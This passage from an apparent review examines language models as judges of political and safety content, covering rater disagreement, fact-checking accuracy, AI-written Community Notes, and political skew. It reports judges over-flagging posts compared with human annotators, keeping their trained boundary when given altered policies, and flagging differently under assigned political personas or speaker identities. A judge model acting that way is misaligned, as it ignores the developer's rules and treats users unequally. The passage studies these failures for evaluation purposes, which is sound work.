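Oesterling and colleagues suggest helping outvoted groups by adding each group's distinctive reasons for calling something unsafe to a model of the majority's rules. Their models contain only reasons to flag, so the additions can only make the policy stricter. That may suit a group that the majority has failed to protect. But in a political dispute, the outvoted side may think the majority flags too much, and this remedy would not help it.

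### Raters who could defend either answer

Even a single careful rater can find both labels defensible, for instance when a claim like "voter ID laws suppress votes" is misleading on one reading and fair on another. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas et al., 2025) examines what happens when such a rater has to pick one label.

Suppose that 30 raters in 100 think only "unsafe" is a reasonable label for the post, 30 think only "safe" is, and 40 could accept either. If those 40 choose "safe", 30% of the raters label the post "unsafe". Now suppose an automated judge labels the post many times, and its answers reflect the same mixture of views, but it chooses "unsafe" whenever either label is reasonable. It labels the post "unsafe" 70% of the time. With a cut-off at half, the post is safe according to the raters and unsafe according to the judge, although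 the two differ only in which label they choose when either is reasonable.

The opposite error is possible too. A second post might also get 30% "unsafe" votes, this time from raters who are all certain of their answers. The two posts look identical when raters must choose one label, but 70% of raters could accept "unsafe" for the first and only 30% for the second. A platform that acts when at least half of raters could accept "unsafe" would act only on the first. Guerdan and colleagues treat the threshold as a policy choice for the platform.

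Their alternative to the forced choice is a "response set", in which the rater marks every answer that seems reasonable. When the researchers put both kinds of question to language models, the models handled uncertain cases very differently. For example, when judging the fluency of summaries, a model that had picked the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one from about 10% to 53% of the time, depending on the model.

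These habits can lead a developer to pick the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on eleven rating tasks, including toxicity and factual consistency. They selected one judge by its agreement with forced choices and another by its agreement with response sets, then tested how well each filtered content or estimated how common a property was. The judge selected using forced choices performed up to 31% worse than the one selected using response sets. In one case, selecting by a standard agreement measure added 28 percentage points to the error in the estimated share of fluent summaries.

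These losses partly depend on an assumption about how people resolve doubt. The existing datasets contained only forced choices from people, so the researchers tried a range of values taken from the models. The tasks were also not political. Still, the mechanism requires only that people and judges handle doubt differently, which is more likely when a safety policy doesn't explain what to do with doubtful cases.

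Their first recommendation is therefore to tell raters how to handle such cases, for instance by adding a clearly defined "maybe" (a later section examines the problems with labels that have more levels). Where that isn't possible, they recommend collecting response sets. A developer who already has a large set of forced choices doesn't need to start again, because response sets for about 100 items recovered most of the benefit in their experiments.

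### Where two labels are enough

Despite these problems, there is a good case for keeping the label binary, because a platform either removes a comment or leaves it up, and a guard model either stops a message or lets it through. Gordon and colleagues make this point against models that predict the full spread of opinion. Even if such a model predicts perfectly how people divide, many users will still object to the one decision that follows.

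Two labels are also simpler to audit. The policy needs to define only one boundary, and a test needs to count only two kinds of error: acceptable items the judge flagged and harmful items it missed. Each further level adds a boundary on which raters can disagree. The students who relabelled WildGuardMix had no definition of the two uncertain levels and had to use their own judgment.

Clear falsehoods don't need a middle level. If a post gives the wrong election date and the policy prohibits false voting information, "unsafe" is a better label than "controversial".

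In the example with 100 claims, two separate panels of three raters would reach opposite verdicts on a clear claim only 1.4% of the time. On a contested claim they would do so 45.6% of the time, so the label would depend almost as much on the choice of panel as on the claim. This suggests that a binary label is a sound basis for action on clear claims. On contested claims it is dependable only if the policy settles the doubtful cases in advance, for example with a rule that a claim with one fair reading counts as safe.

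Even when the action is binary, a developer can store the raters' votes or the judge's probability instead of a binary label, and apply a cut-off only when acting. The developer can then use different cut-offs for blocking messages and for counting harmful answers.

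## How consistent and accurate are models as judges of political claims?

A judge can fall short of the ceiling set by human disagreement for two main reasons. It may get the facts wrong, or it may get them right but apply a different rule from the one in its prompt. Researchers have tested for both problems, but rarely in the same experiment. Some compare a judge with other models instead of with people, which is cheaper but gives results that are much harder to interpret.

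### Reproducing PolitiFact's ratings

In *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Meta and DeepSeek claims from the PolitiFact archive and compared the models' verdicts with PolitiFact's. Their main results cover more than 6,000 claims from 2007 to 2024. The models could choose any of PolitiFact's six ratings or answer "Not Enough Information".

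The scores are macro F1. For a single rating, such as Half True, F1 combines precision (how many of the model's Half True verdicts match PolitiFact's) with recall (how many of PolitiFact's Half True claims the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro F1 is the plain average of the six F1 scores, one for each rating, so a rare rating counts as much as a common one. Suppose PolitiFact had rated 40 of 100 claims False and given each of the other five ratings to 12 claims. A model that always answered False would be right 40% of the time. Its F1 would be 0.57 for False and 0 for the other five, so its macro F1 would be only 0.10.

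Standard models scored about 0.1 to 0.3 when they had only the claim and the name of whoever made it. Built-in reasoning didn't consistently help. The models that improved with it gained only 0.06 on average, and one Gemini model did slightly worse.

These scores are poor, but they would look better if the models only had to choose between true and false. Under macro F1, confusing Half True with Mostly True lowers a model's score as much as confusing True with Pants on Fire. A fact-checker from another newsroom would also lose points, since outlets often differ by a level on partly true statements. DeVerna and colleagues cite an earlier study in which GPT-3 matched PolitiFact on nearly 70% of claims when the only options were true and false. On the six-level scale, its accuracy ranged from 10% to 47% depending on the rating.

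Web search helped some models a great deal and others not at all. It raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50 and that of its smaller version by 0.35, while Google's Gemini models did worse with search than without it and almost never cited a source. In 44% to 46% of their answers, the GPT models linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. Some of their improvement therefore came from looking up the answer. (The next section covers the political lean of the sources they cited.)

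Models scored highest when DeVerna and colleagues gave them summaries of PolitiFact's articles. A program picked the three, six or nine summaries closest to each claim, and with six, the right one was among them 98% of the time. GPT-4o scored 0.90 and DeepSeek-V3 0.89. DeVerna and colleagues conclude that models can rate claims correctly when given good evidence and are limited mainly by access to the right information.

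The experiment doesn't establish that models can weigh evidence, because every summary ended with PolitiFact's verdict in brackets. A model could get a high score by finding the summary that matched the claim and copying the verdict. A better test would have to leave out the verdicts, and preferably the articles' conclusions too.

Copying fact-checkers' verdicts is still useful because politicians repeat themselves. A model with a good database of fact-checks could label a familiar hoax almost as reliably as the fact-checkers did, but the database would help much less with a claim that nobody has checked.

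All 15 models date from March 2025 or earlier, so their unaided scores are a poor guide to the models that developers use now. The results on search and reasoning are probably the most outdated, since both features were fairly new at the time. The problem with the 0.90 score is unrelated to the models' age.

### AI-written Community Notes

X now lets developers run AI accounts that write Community Notes. Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, built one that searched the web and X for evidence and wrote a note if it judged the evidence sufficient. Between November 2025 and January 2026, the account published 1,614 notes, which Li and Bakker compared with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. X told raters which notes came from an AI.

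Raters on the left, in the centre and on the right all marked a larger share of the AI notes helpful, but the size of the advantage varied. Li and Bakker scored ratings from 0 (not helpful) to 1 (helpful) and adjusted for differences between individual notes and raters. When they sorted raters into three groups, the AI notes' advantage was about 0.10 among neutral and left-leaning raters but only about 0.01 among right-leaning ones. The AI notes did especially well on health and conspiracy theories, where authoritative sources are easy to find.

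X displayed 13% of the AI notes and 18% of the human ones. This comparison is unfair to the AI because late notes attract fewer ratings, and the AI had to wait until enough users had flagged a post before writing about it. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness than the human ones (0.21 versus 0.18). The difference in how many notes X would have displayed under these scores was not statistically significant.

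Purnell (2026), in *AI Writers on Community Notes*, found a much larger advantage in seven months of data from all 24 active AI accounts. X displayed 18.0% of their notes and 8.9% of human notes. Purnell wrote the review for the R Street Institute, a think tank, and uses it to argue against prescriptive rules on content moderation. A more important problem is that the AI and human notes were about different posts. Human volunteers can write notes about anything, including opinions, while the AI accounts had to choose from posts that many users had already flagged.

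Purnell also found that, among notes that received a final verdict, 88.8% of the AI notes succeeded, compared with 68.5% of the human ones. This comparison leaves out notes that X's algorithm holds back because their support comes from one political side, so it is least informative about contested claims.

Neither study measures accuracy directly, since a rater can find a note helpful without checking it. Writing notes also differs from judging, because an AI note writer can skip a post if the evidence is thin, while an automated judge has to label everything it receives. Raters' most common complaint about AI notes in Purnell's data was that they were unnecessary. Deciding that a post needs no correction is closer to a judge's task than writing the correction is, and the AI accounts seem to have been weaker at it.

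### How often models agree with each other

Accuracy tests need human verdicts, which are scarce for new claims, but models can be compared with each other without them. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a study by the fact-checking company Lenz with co-authors at Bocconi University and the American College of Sofia, tested five models on 1,000 claims that users submitted to Lenz from May 2026 onwards. The models were Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.5 and Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research, all with web search. Claude Opus 4.8 replaced Fable 5 on the roughly 140 claims where the latter returned no usable answer. Lenz has a commercial interest in the result, because evidence that chatbots contradict each other makes a dedicated fact-checking service more attractive. It has published the individual verdicts, so others can check the counts.

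All five models chose the same verdict on 365 of the 997 claims with complete results, or 37%. On 348 of those 365, the verdict was either True or False. The table covers the claims on which at least three models agreed:

| Majority verdict | Claims | Share on which all five agreed |
|---|---|---|
| True | 502 | 54% |
| Mostly True | 129 | 5% |
| Mixed | 30 | 7% |
| Mostly False | 76 | 11% |
| False | 148 | 51% |

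Most of the disagreements were small. On 77% of all claims, the five verdicts were within one level of each other, and only 34 claims (3%) received both a True and a False. Political claims were close to the average, with some disagreement on 66% of them and a gap of two levels or more on 25%. Professional fact-checkers also agree on clear cases and disagree about partly true ones.

Some of the disagreement arises because some models use the middle of the scale less than others, so two models can disagree often even if they assess the evidence in the same way. Gemini rated 83% of the claims either True or False, while Sonar did so for only 43%. These two models gave the same verdict 49% of the time, the lowest figure for any pair.

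Lenz had no human verdicts to compare with, but the counts do set an upper limit on accuracy. If each claim has exactly one correct verdict, then all five models can be right when they agree, at most four when one dissents, at most three when two dissent, and at most two when no verdict has a majority. The highest possible average accuracy is therefore

(365 × 5 + 246 × 4 + 274 × 3 + 112 × 2) / (997 × 5) ≈ 0.77

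or 77%. The true figure could be much lower, because five models can agree on a wrong answer. The limit also applies only to the five-level scale, on which careful people might reasonably choose neighbouring verdicts.

Each model also rated its confidence from 1 to 10, and 76% of the ratings were 9 or 10. Verdicts were two or more levels apart on only 3% of the 451 claims where every model gave at least 9, but on 54% of the 149 claims where at least one model gave 6 or less. The lowest rating in a group of models is therefore a useful sign of whether they may disagree. One model's rating alone is harder to interpret, since Claude averaged 8.2 and Gemini 9.5 on the same claims.

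### The gun-control answers

High overall agreement between judges can hide a serious problem on one subject. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to judge 27,828 chatbot answers about abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism, gun control and, as a harmless comparison, pineapple on pizza. The two models first labeled each answer as taking a position, refusing to take one, or presenting one side as if it were the accepted view. They chose the same label 93.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.885.

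The two judges then used a 0-to-10 scale to score the answers that took a side. Their scores were strongly correlated (0.92), but 806 pairs of scores differed by at least three points. Of those pairs, 507 were for answers about gun control, which made up only about a seventh of the answers that both judges scored.

The two judges scored answers on guns differently because many of the answers were so short, not because of political differences between the judges. Timoneda's simulated users asked whether people should "just have free access to guns" and then pressed for a straight answer, so the chatbots often replied with a bare "Yes" or "No". The judges were given the subject but not the conversation. GPT-5.5 gave every bare "Yes" a 0, for unrestricted access, and nearly every bare "No" a 6. Claude gave both a 5, the midpoint of the scale.

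The choice of judge affected one of the study's findings. Timoneda tested whether chatbots gave more pro-gun answers to users who had spoken against abortion. According to GPT-5.5's scores, Grok clearly did. Claude's scores showed a much smaller effect that could easily have been chance. Someone who used only Claude as a judge would have missed the pattern, even though the two judges' scores matched closely overall.

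Timoneda also hand-scored 700 answers about abortion from a pilot with an earlier GPT model. The judges assigned a position to 145 of them, and the judges' average scores for those answers correlated with the hand scores at 0.74. In the main study, the two judges' scores on abortion correlated with each other at 0.92. The samples differ, and the pilot answers covered only the permissive half of the scale, which tends to lower a correlation. Still, the agreement between judges is not a reliable estimate of their agreement with people.

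### Agreement with models and with people

*From Repetition to Recognition* (Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement on the same items. Two people and two models decided whether short statements could work as disinformation narratives, meaning general messages that many misleading posts have in common. The models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, each answered in four roles, such as fact-checker and investigative journalist, and the researchers took the majority answer.

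Across four sets of statements, the models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.76 to 0.83, and the two people agreed with each other at 0.50 to 0.58. The models agreed with the people at 0.53 to 0.64, but this comparison includes only statements on which the two people gave the same answer, so it leaves out the hardest ones. The similar ranges therefore don't show that models match people as well as people match each other.

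Gemma accepted more statements as disinformation narratives than either person did in all four sets, by 4 to 28 percentage points. Qwen did so in two of the four. Upravitelev and colleagues conclude that the judges share a distribution of answers that is not the human one. (Gemma had also written the statements from the source texts, which might have made it readier to accept them, but Qwen had not.)

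The comparison relies on only two human annotators, who also co-wrote the paper and disagreed on about a quarter of the statements. Some of their decisions are also open to dispute. For example, both accepted the statement that "market-driven energy production is superior to government regulation and restrictive environmental mandates", which many people would call an ordinary political opinion. The study is therefore good evidence that models can agree with each other more than with people, but weak evidence that the people were right. In the 2024 election dataset, models were also far more consistent with one another than the crowd workers were.

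### Why shared errors matter

Two judges that agree are either both right or both making the same mistake. How much their agreement is worth depends on how often they make the same mistakes. Suppose two judges apply a two-way label and each is right 80% of the time:

| | Both wrong | Exactly one wrong | Agreement | Right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 4% | 32% | 68% | 94% |
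| Mostly shared errors | 15% | 10% | 90% | 83% |
| Identical errors | 20% | 0% | 100% | 80% |

All the judges in the table are equally accurate, but confirmation from a second judge is most useful in the pair that agrees least. In the last row, the second judge adds no information. A developer who saw only the agreement column would probably choose the wrong pair.

The same problem limits voting. If five judges were each right 80% of the time and made independent errors, their majority vote would be right 94% of the time. If they all made the same errors, the vote would be right only 80% of the time.

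Language models can share errors because they learn from much of the same text, they find the same web pages when they search, and developers often train one model on another's labels. Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement because, if a claim has only one correct label, disagreement proves that at least one judge is wrong. To learn more than that, the developer needs some human labels.

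### Do judges follow the policy?

A developer also needs the judge to apply the developer's own rules. Alloula and colleagues tested 13 judges, including three guard models, by changing the safety policy and counting how many labels changed. They call this steerability. For judge j, an original policy s and a new policy s′, it is

Steer_j = (1/N) × Σ 1{f_j(x_i | s′) ≠ f_j(x_i | s)}

The term after the sum is 1 if the label for text i changes and 0 if it doesn't, so the result is the share of the N texts whose labels change. Context-sensitivity is the same calculation, but with the policy held fixed and background information, such as the meaning of a slang term, added to the text. Neither measure shows whether a change was correct, so Alloula and colleagues also compared the labels with human ones.

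One altered policy made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made every mention of a risky subject unsafe, even a neutral request for self-harm support services. On a set of prompts in four languages, the new policies should have changed more than 15% of the labels, but the judges changed only about 5%. Removing the policy from the prompt made almost no difference to accuracy under the original rules. The judges had evidently learned a similar boundary in training and kept using it.

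A high score under a conventional policy therefore doesn't prove that the judge used the policy. If a developer adds an unusual rule, such as counting a political claim with one fair reading as safe, the judge could keep giving its usual labels without the developer noticing.

Two further tests suggest that the judges could follow the instructions but that their safety training interfered. In the first, most judges had no trouble applying an absurd policy under which only ball sports were unsafe, although the Claude models and a small Cohere model mislabeled 15% to 45% of texts that were harmful in the ordinary sense but had nothing to do with sport. The second test kept the altered policies but replaced "safe" and "unsafe" with the neutral labels 1 and 2, a change developers could easily try. Steerability more than doubled, although it still fell short of what the policies required.

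The judges made better use of background information, at least when it was new to them. Explanations of recent slang and events raised their average F1 by 0.06 on English prompts about things that appeared after July 2024. Explanations of regional terms brought no consistent benefit on the multilingual prompts, probably because most judges could already interpret the terms. Irrelevant explanations did little harm. These results are moderately encouraging for political claims, because a judge with no information about a new rumour may make use of a note about it. A judge that consistently relies on outdated information would probably be harder to correct, since the judges changed their labels least on familiar material.

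### Detailed rules on Bluesky

A study of real posts found more favourable results. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) collected 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and labelled them by hand under its rules. They then gave several models increasingly detailed versions of the policy, from just the names and definitions of the labels to 177 rules with reasons and specific exceptions.

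Given only the definitions, the models flagged far more posts than the human annotators. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and brought the better models closer to the human rate. F1 also rose, by up to 25%, so the models were not just flagging fewer posts at random. Showing Gemini 3.5 earlier moderation decisions instead of the rules worked about as well, but took around three times as long and cost three times as much.

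The models still made many errors after this improvement. Among 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the annotators considered 27 unsafe. With the full policy, Gemini 3.5 had a precision of 0.55 and a recall of 0.67, so it caught about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 others. GPT-5.6 caught about 16 and wrongly flagged about 35. Both had a much higher F1 than Bluesky's own system, which wrongly flagged no posts in this sample but caught only about three unsafe ones. Because so few posts were labeled unsafe, changing a few labels would noticeably change any of these scores.

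The two studies can be reconciled if models follow a rule that refines their usual boundary more readily than one that reverses it. Alloula and colleagues wrote rules that contradicted what the judges had learned, while Bluesky's detailed rules mostly clarified where an ordinary boundary lies. Even on Bluesky, 95% to 96% of a model's labels stayed the same whichever version of the policy it received, presumably because most posts were clear cases.

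Guard models did worse in this test too. Llama Guard scored an F1 of 0.14 on the random posts, compared with 0.44 for the general-purpose model that Meta built it from, and providing the full policy didn't close the gap. Training on one set of safety categories seems to have made Llama Guard less able to apply another.

Bluesky's labels cover sexual, graphic, rude, intolerant and threatening posts, but not false claims. The closest case to a political dispute is the boundary between rude and safe. When Gemma 4 called a post rude and Qwen3.5 called it safe, Gemma tended to cite the definition of rudeness and Qwen the exceptions to it. These citations may not reveal how the models reached their labels, but they point to a likely problem with contested claims, where one rule prohibits misleading statements and another protects political opinion. If the policy doesn't rank the two rules, judges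 that disagree can each cite one to support their label.

### Local political language

Developers can change a judge's boundary by retraining the model as well as by prompting it. Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) did this for Taiwan in *TWGuard*, using prompts from a Taiwanese chatbot and a popular online forum. They point out that the appropriate label can differ between places that share a language. A prompt about same-sex marriage may need different labels in Singapore and Taiwan, and one Mandarin word usually means "daughter-in-law" in Taiwan but often "wife" elsewhere.

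Chu and colleagues trained a new guard model from Llama Guard 3 on about 16,000 labelled prompts. Its F1 was 0.289 higher than Llama Guard's. It wrongly flagged about 0.2% of safe prompts, compared with about 3.9% for the strongest existing alternative, a 94.9% reduction in the false positive rate. The researchers list Taiwanese political terms, internet slang and mixtures of Mandarin and Taiwanese Hokkien among the main sources of error for existing guard models. A guard model that can't interpret a country's political vocabulary may wrongly flag prompts that contain a party nickname or a term for national identity.

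The improvement may be smaller in practice. The test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, so the new model had also learned where the team drew the line between safe and unsafe prompts. Existing moderation tools had already scored the safe prompts as low in toxicity, which probably made false alarms easier to avoid. Retraining also builds the new boundary into the model, so the model would need retraining again when the policy or the political vocabulary changed.

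### Wording and style

Phrasing can also affect a judge's verdict. Alloula and colleagues cite several studies in which small changes to a response or to the judge's prompt had large effects on the verdict. In one of them, *Safer or luckier?* (2025), Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that apologetic phrasing could change which of two responses a judge considered safer. Chatbots often apologise when they refuse a harmful request, so a judge may have learned to associate apologies with safety. Such a judge could overrate the safety of a response that apologises and then repeats a false claim about an election.

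Tone is probably the more common risk for political content. A judge may rate an accurate accusation in angry language as more harmful than a false one written like a news report. The Lenz study can't show how large this effect is, because the company rewrote every claim in neutral, unambiguous language before giving it to the models. That was sensible for comparing factual verdicts, but the models would probably agree less on the original wording.

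The wording of the instructions also matters. For one part of the political audit, Timoneda had the two judges score how far chatbots' replies leaned towards legal or illegal abortion. The first instructions, which told the judges to treat any pushback as a lean away from the user's side, were ambiguous when a user wanted no exceptions to a ban and the chatbot argued for a few. One judge gave such a reply a 6 because it opposed the user, and the other gave it a 3 because it still favoured a near-total ban. In a small pilot, the judges' scores had a correlation of −0.17. After Timoneda told them to score only the position the reply itself supported, the correlation on another small sample was 0.73.

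Both samples were tiny, with 40 calls to the judges in the first and 30 replies in the second, so the exact figures mean little. But the case suggests that when two judges disagree about political content, a developer should first read a few of the disputed items alongside the instructions, because an ambiguous rule is much easier to fix than a model. The developer can then check whether tone affects the label by rewriting the same claim in calm, angry and apologetic versions.

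## Do judge models favour one political side?

A judge's overall accuracy can hide which side its mistakes hurt more. Suppose two parties each write half of the acceptable posts on a platform. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of one party's acceptable posts and 10% of the other's has a political skew, but its overall false positive rate is 6%, the same as that of an unskewed judge that wrongly flags 6% of each party's.

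Researchers use the word "bias" for three problems. A model may state opinions that are closer to one party's than to the other's. It may treat two texts differently when only their politics differ. Or it may make more errors on one side's posts than on the other's. Only the last two directly concern harm labels. A model that praises carbon taxes whenever it is asked for an essay about them could still judge posts for and against them by the same standard.

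There is good evidence that most models state left-of-centre opinions by default. Evidence about their harm labels is much more limited and doesn't establish a consistent default lean in either direction.

### Swapping the speaker or the side

A matched-pair test checks whether a judge model treats political sides equally. The tester writes two versions of a text that differ only in their politics and has the judge label each one separately. In some tests the claim stays the same but the speaker changes from a Democratic senator to a Republican one. In others the claim itself changes, so that "Democrats want to ruin this country" becomes "Republicans want to ruin this country".

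The tester should record which version the judge flags when the two labels differ. Suppose a judge labels 1,000 pairs and gives both versions the same label in 940 of them, so its consistency is 94%. If it flags only the Democratic version in 30 of the remaining pairs and only the Republican version in the other 30, it is inconsistent but has no skew. If the split is 10 and 50, its consistency is still 94%, but it flags Republican versions more often by (50 − 10) / 1,000, or 4 percentage points.

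The test doesn't need reference labels, which is a great advantage with contested claims. People can disagree about the correct label as long as they agree that both versions deserve the same one. But the two versions often deserve different labels. Swapping the parties can make a true claim false, as with "Democrats won control of the House of Representatives in 2018." It can also change the likely harm, for example if someone has just attacked members of one group. The speaker's identity may also be relevant evidence, since "I voted against the bill" is true of some senators and false of others.

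Testers can use real claims instead of artificial swaps, but closely matched pairs are rare. The claims that fraud decided the 2020 presidential election and that Russia altered vote totals in 2016 are both unsupported, and each appeals to the side that lost. But belief in the 2020 claim helped cause a riot at the Capitol, so a policy based on likely harm could reasonably treat that claim as more dangerous.

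A judge can also pass the test and still have unequal error rates. One that flags every post containing a swear word treats matched posts identically but wrongly flags more posts from whichever side swears more. A judge that labels every post safe passes too. A developer therefore needs to measure errors on real posts as well.

### The opinions models state

In *IssueBench*, Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) measured the opinions models express when people ask for help with writing. They drew 212 political issues and thousands of templates, such as "write a blog about", from real users' prompts, then gave 636,000 combinations to eight models from late 2024. Llama 3.1 70B rated the answers on a scale from wholly positive to wholly negative. It was also one of the eight models tested, but when checked against human labels, it almost never mistook a positive answer for a negative one.

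For 20 of the issues, the researchers could compare the models with American voters who had answered questions on the website iSideWith. They placed both on a scale from −1, where everyone is opposed, to +1, where everyone is in favour. The models were closer to Democratic than to Republican voters on all but three issues. On average, they were about 0.3 points from Democrats and 0.8 from Republicans. On legalising same-sex marriage, for instance, the models scored between 0.91 and 0.95, while Republican voters scored −0.24.

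The direction of this result is more reliable than the distances, because the scale measures different things for voters and models. A score near +1 means that nearly all voters support a policy or, for a model, that nearly all of its essays do. One person who mildly supported the policy and wrote a thousand essays about it would also score close to +1. This may be why the models looked more extreme than either party on half of the issues. Democratic voters were almost evenly divided on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the models scored about −0.5. The voters were also volunteers, and the 20 issues may not represent American politics.

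A model can argue against its default opinion. When prompts presented an issue as good, GPT-4o-mini's answers were consistently positive for 167 of the 212 issues, and when prompts presented it as bad, they were consistently negative for 197. But the more positively the model wrote about an issue by default, the harder it was to get a wholly negative text. A judge could have similar difficulty setting aside a strong default, though this experiment didn't test judges on harm labels.

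### Accurate statements or skewed data?

Models could lean left because the text they learned from does, or because the people who rated their answers during training did. They could also lean left because developers train them to be accurate, and accurate statements on some subjects may agree more with the left. Röttger and colleagues suggest that a model may support same-sex marriage because its developer trained it to encourage fairness and kindness, without anyone intending to favour Democrats. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

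Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of accuracy in an older experiment, reported in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*. They studied reward models, which score texts so that another model can learn to produce ones that score well. They took four collections of true and false statements, including school science and facts from Wikipedia, removed the few political items they could find, and trained open models of three sizes on each collection. The 12 resulting reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning statement on the same topic. Eleven of the 12 gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the lean usually grew with model size.

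This result doesn't establish that left-leaning statements are more accurate. One statement in such tests is that LGBTQ+ people should have the same rights as other citizens, and training a model on science questions could not teach it whether to agree. The direction of the lean also varied by topic. Left-leaning statements did especially well on labour unions, while right-leaning ones scored higher on taxes and the death penalty. Accuracy could therefore explain the whole pattern only if the facts favoured the right on the death penalty.

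More plausibly, the models had already learned which political opinions tend to appear alongside careful factual writing, so training them to prefer true statements would also have raised the scores of those opinions. Fulay and colleagues tested a simpler version of this idea, in which false statements and right-leaning statements share features of style, such as using "not" more often. They trained a basic model that used only three-word sequences. It reproduced the lean on just one of the four collections, so simple features of style probably don't explain most of it.

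Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by scoring factual statements and value statements separately. If a judge model leans to one side because it is accurate, the lean should follow the evidence on factual statements, whichever side that favours, and disappear on value statements. A lean that comes from associations in the training text should appear on both.

The reward models had at most 6.9 billion parameters, and GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements, so the size of the lean is weak evidence of how far current judges lean. The experiment still suggests that training on uncontroversial facts may not produce a politically neutral judge.

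### Judges with assigned politics

*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether political views can affect harm labels by assigning such views to models. Each model took a 62-question political test while playing each of 200,000 invented personas. The test placed each persona on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from authoritarian to libertarian. The models then labelled posts as hateful or not while playing the personas with the most extreme results.

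Overall accuracy barely changed. On 10,000 posts from a collection about identity groups, Llama-3.1-70B was right 78.9% of the time with authoritarian right-wing personas and 77.9% of the time with libertarian left-wing ones. But its recall, the share of hateful posts it caught, rose from 0.738 to 0.835. The other published rates imply roughly these counts:

| Of 10,000 posts, about 2,180 of them hateful | Authoritarian right | Libertarian left |
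|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts caught | 1,610 | 1,820 |
| Acceptable posts wrongly flagged | 1,540 | 1,860 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 24% |

With the libertarian left-wing personas, the model caught about 210 more hateful posts and wrongly flagged about 320 more acceptable ones. These changes nearly cancel out in the accuracy figure. Recall was higher with libertarian right-wing personas (0.809) than with authoritarian left-wing ones (0.792), so economic views were not the only cause of the differences.

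A second test used 688 Reddit statements that attacked political groups, all with the reference label "hateful". The table shows the share that Llama-3.1-70B flagged:

| Target of the attack | Left-wing personas | Right-wing personas |
|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 69.6% | 51.0% |
| Communists | 68.8% | 55.0% |
| Democrats | 64.9% | 49.0% |
| Left-wingers | 61.2% | 41.4% |
| Right-wingers | 63.1% | 75.9% |
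| Republicans | 55.5% | 68.0% |
| Conservatives | 53.9% | 61.6% |

The model was more likely to flag an attack when its assigned persona belonged to the side under attack. Qwen2.5-32B behaved the same way. The much smaller Llama-3.1-8B instead flagged more attacks on every group when given left-wing personas, 60.1% overall compared with 42.7% when given right-wing ones.

These figures can be compared across a row but not down a column. Both kinds of persona labelled the same attacks on Republicans, but the attacks on Democrats were different statements and may have been harsher or milder. Because every statement was hateful, the test also can't measure how often a persona leads a model to flag acceptable criticism of the persona's side. Such false alarms are probably a bigger concern in ordinary political debate.

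Tests with extreme political personas show how a judge can behave when given such a persona, but not how it leans by default. The results are most relevant to developers who give their judges a role, such as a civil-rights lawyer or a retired police officer. These developers should check whether the role changes the judge's errors on each political side, since a test of overall accuracy could easily miss such a change.

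When models are not assigned a role, their errors can be hard to interpret. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, report that models often classified neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models also recognised 19.2% of "Far Left" content but only 2.0% of "Far Right" content. Both results could occur if a model places every article a step further left than the reference labels do, since it would then classify neutral articles as left-leaning and far-right ones as right-leaning.

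It isn't clear which side such a shift would favour. People with strong views often see neutral coverage as hostile to their own side, so a left-wing reader might be expected to place a neutral article too far right. The models did the opposite. A judge's stated opinions may therefore be a poor guide to the direction of its errors. (Since the models missed at least four-fifths of the content at either extreme, they were also simply bad at this task.)

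### Who is speaking

Information about the speaker can change a model's verdict on the same words. Germani and Spitale (2025) tested this with speakers' nationalities instead of their parties in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*. Four models wrote 4,800 statements on 24 topics, and each model then rated how far it agreed with every statement. They did this under ten conditions, one with no source and nine with a source such as "a person", "a person from China" or another language model, giving 192,000 ratings in total.

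When the statements were shown without a source, average agreement was above 90% for nearly all combinations of models. Attributing them to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models. DeepSeek's model, which is Chinese, had the largest overall drop, at 6.2 percentage points. On international politics, agreement fell by 24.4 points for DeepSeek's model, 14.2 for Grok 2 and 2.6 for OpenAI's o3-mini.

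Germani and Spitale suggest that the models compare a statement with what they expect its speaker to believe, so hostility to Chinese people is not the only possible explanation for the low ratings. DeepSeek's model rated a statement supporting Taiwan's independence 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to a person from China. The model's explanation was that a Chinese speaker should accept the One-China principle. Grok 2 rated a statement supporting universal healthcare 95% from "a person" and 0% from a person from the USA, with the explanation that it did not fit the American system. These are selected examples, and a model's explanation may not describe how it reached its rating.

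If judges responded to party in the same way, an ordinary matched-pair test could miss the problem. A judge might mark down a Republican who supports a carbon tax and a Democrat who opposes gun control. These errors could cancel out when averaged over many pairs, even though the judge would be penalising people in both parties who disagree with their own side. Testers should therefore report results separately for statements that fit the speaker's party and those that don't. Developers can also leave the speaker's identity out of the prompt when the policy doesn't depend on it.

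### Skew in the evidence

Skew can also arise before the verdict, while a system collects evidence. Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, examined a system in which a small Llama model writes imaginary fact-checking passages about a claim. The system then searches for real documents that resemble them. For 500 claims from AVeriTeC, the researchers instructed the model to write passages supporting each claim and, separately, passages refuting it.

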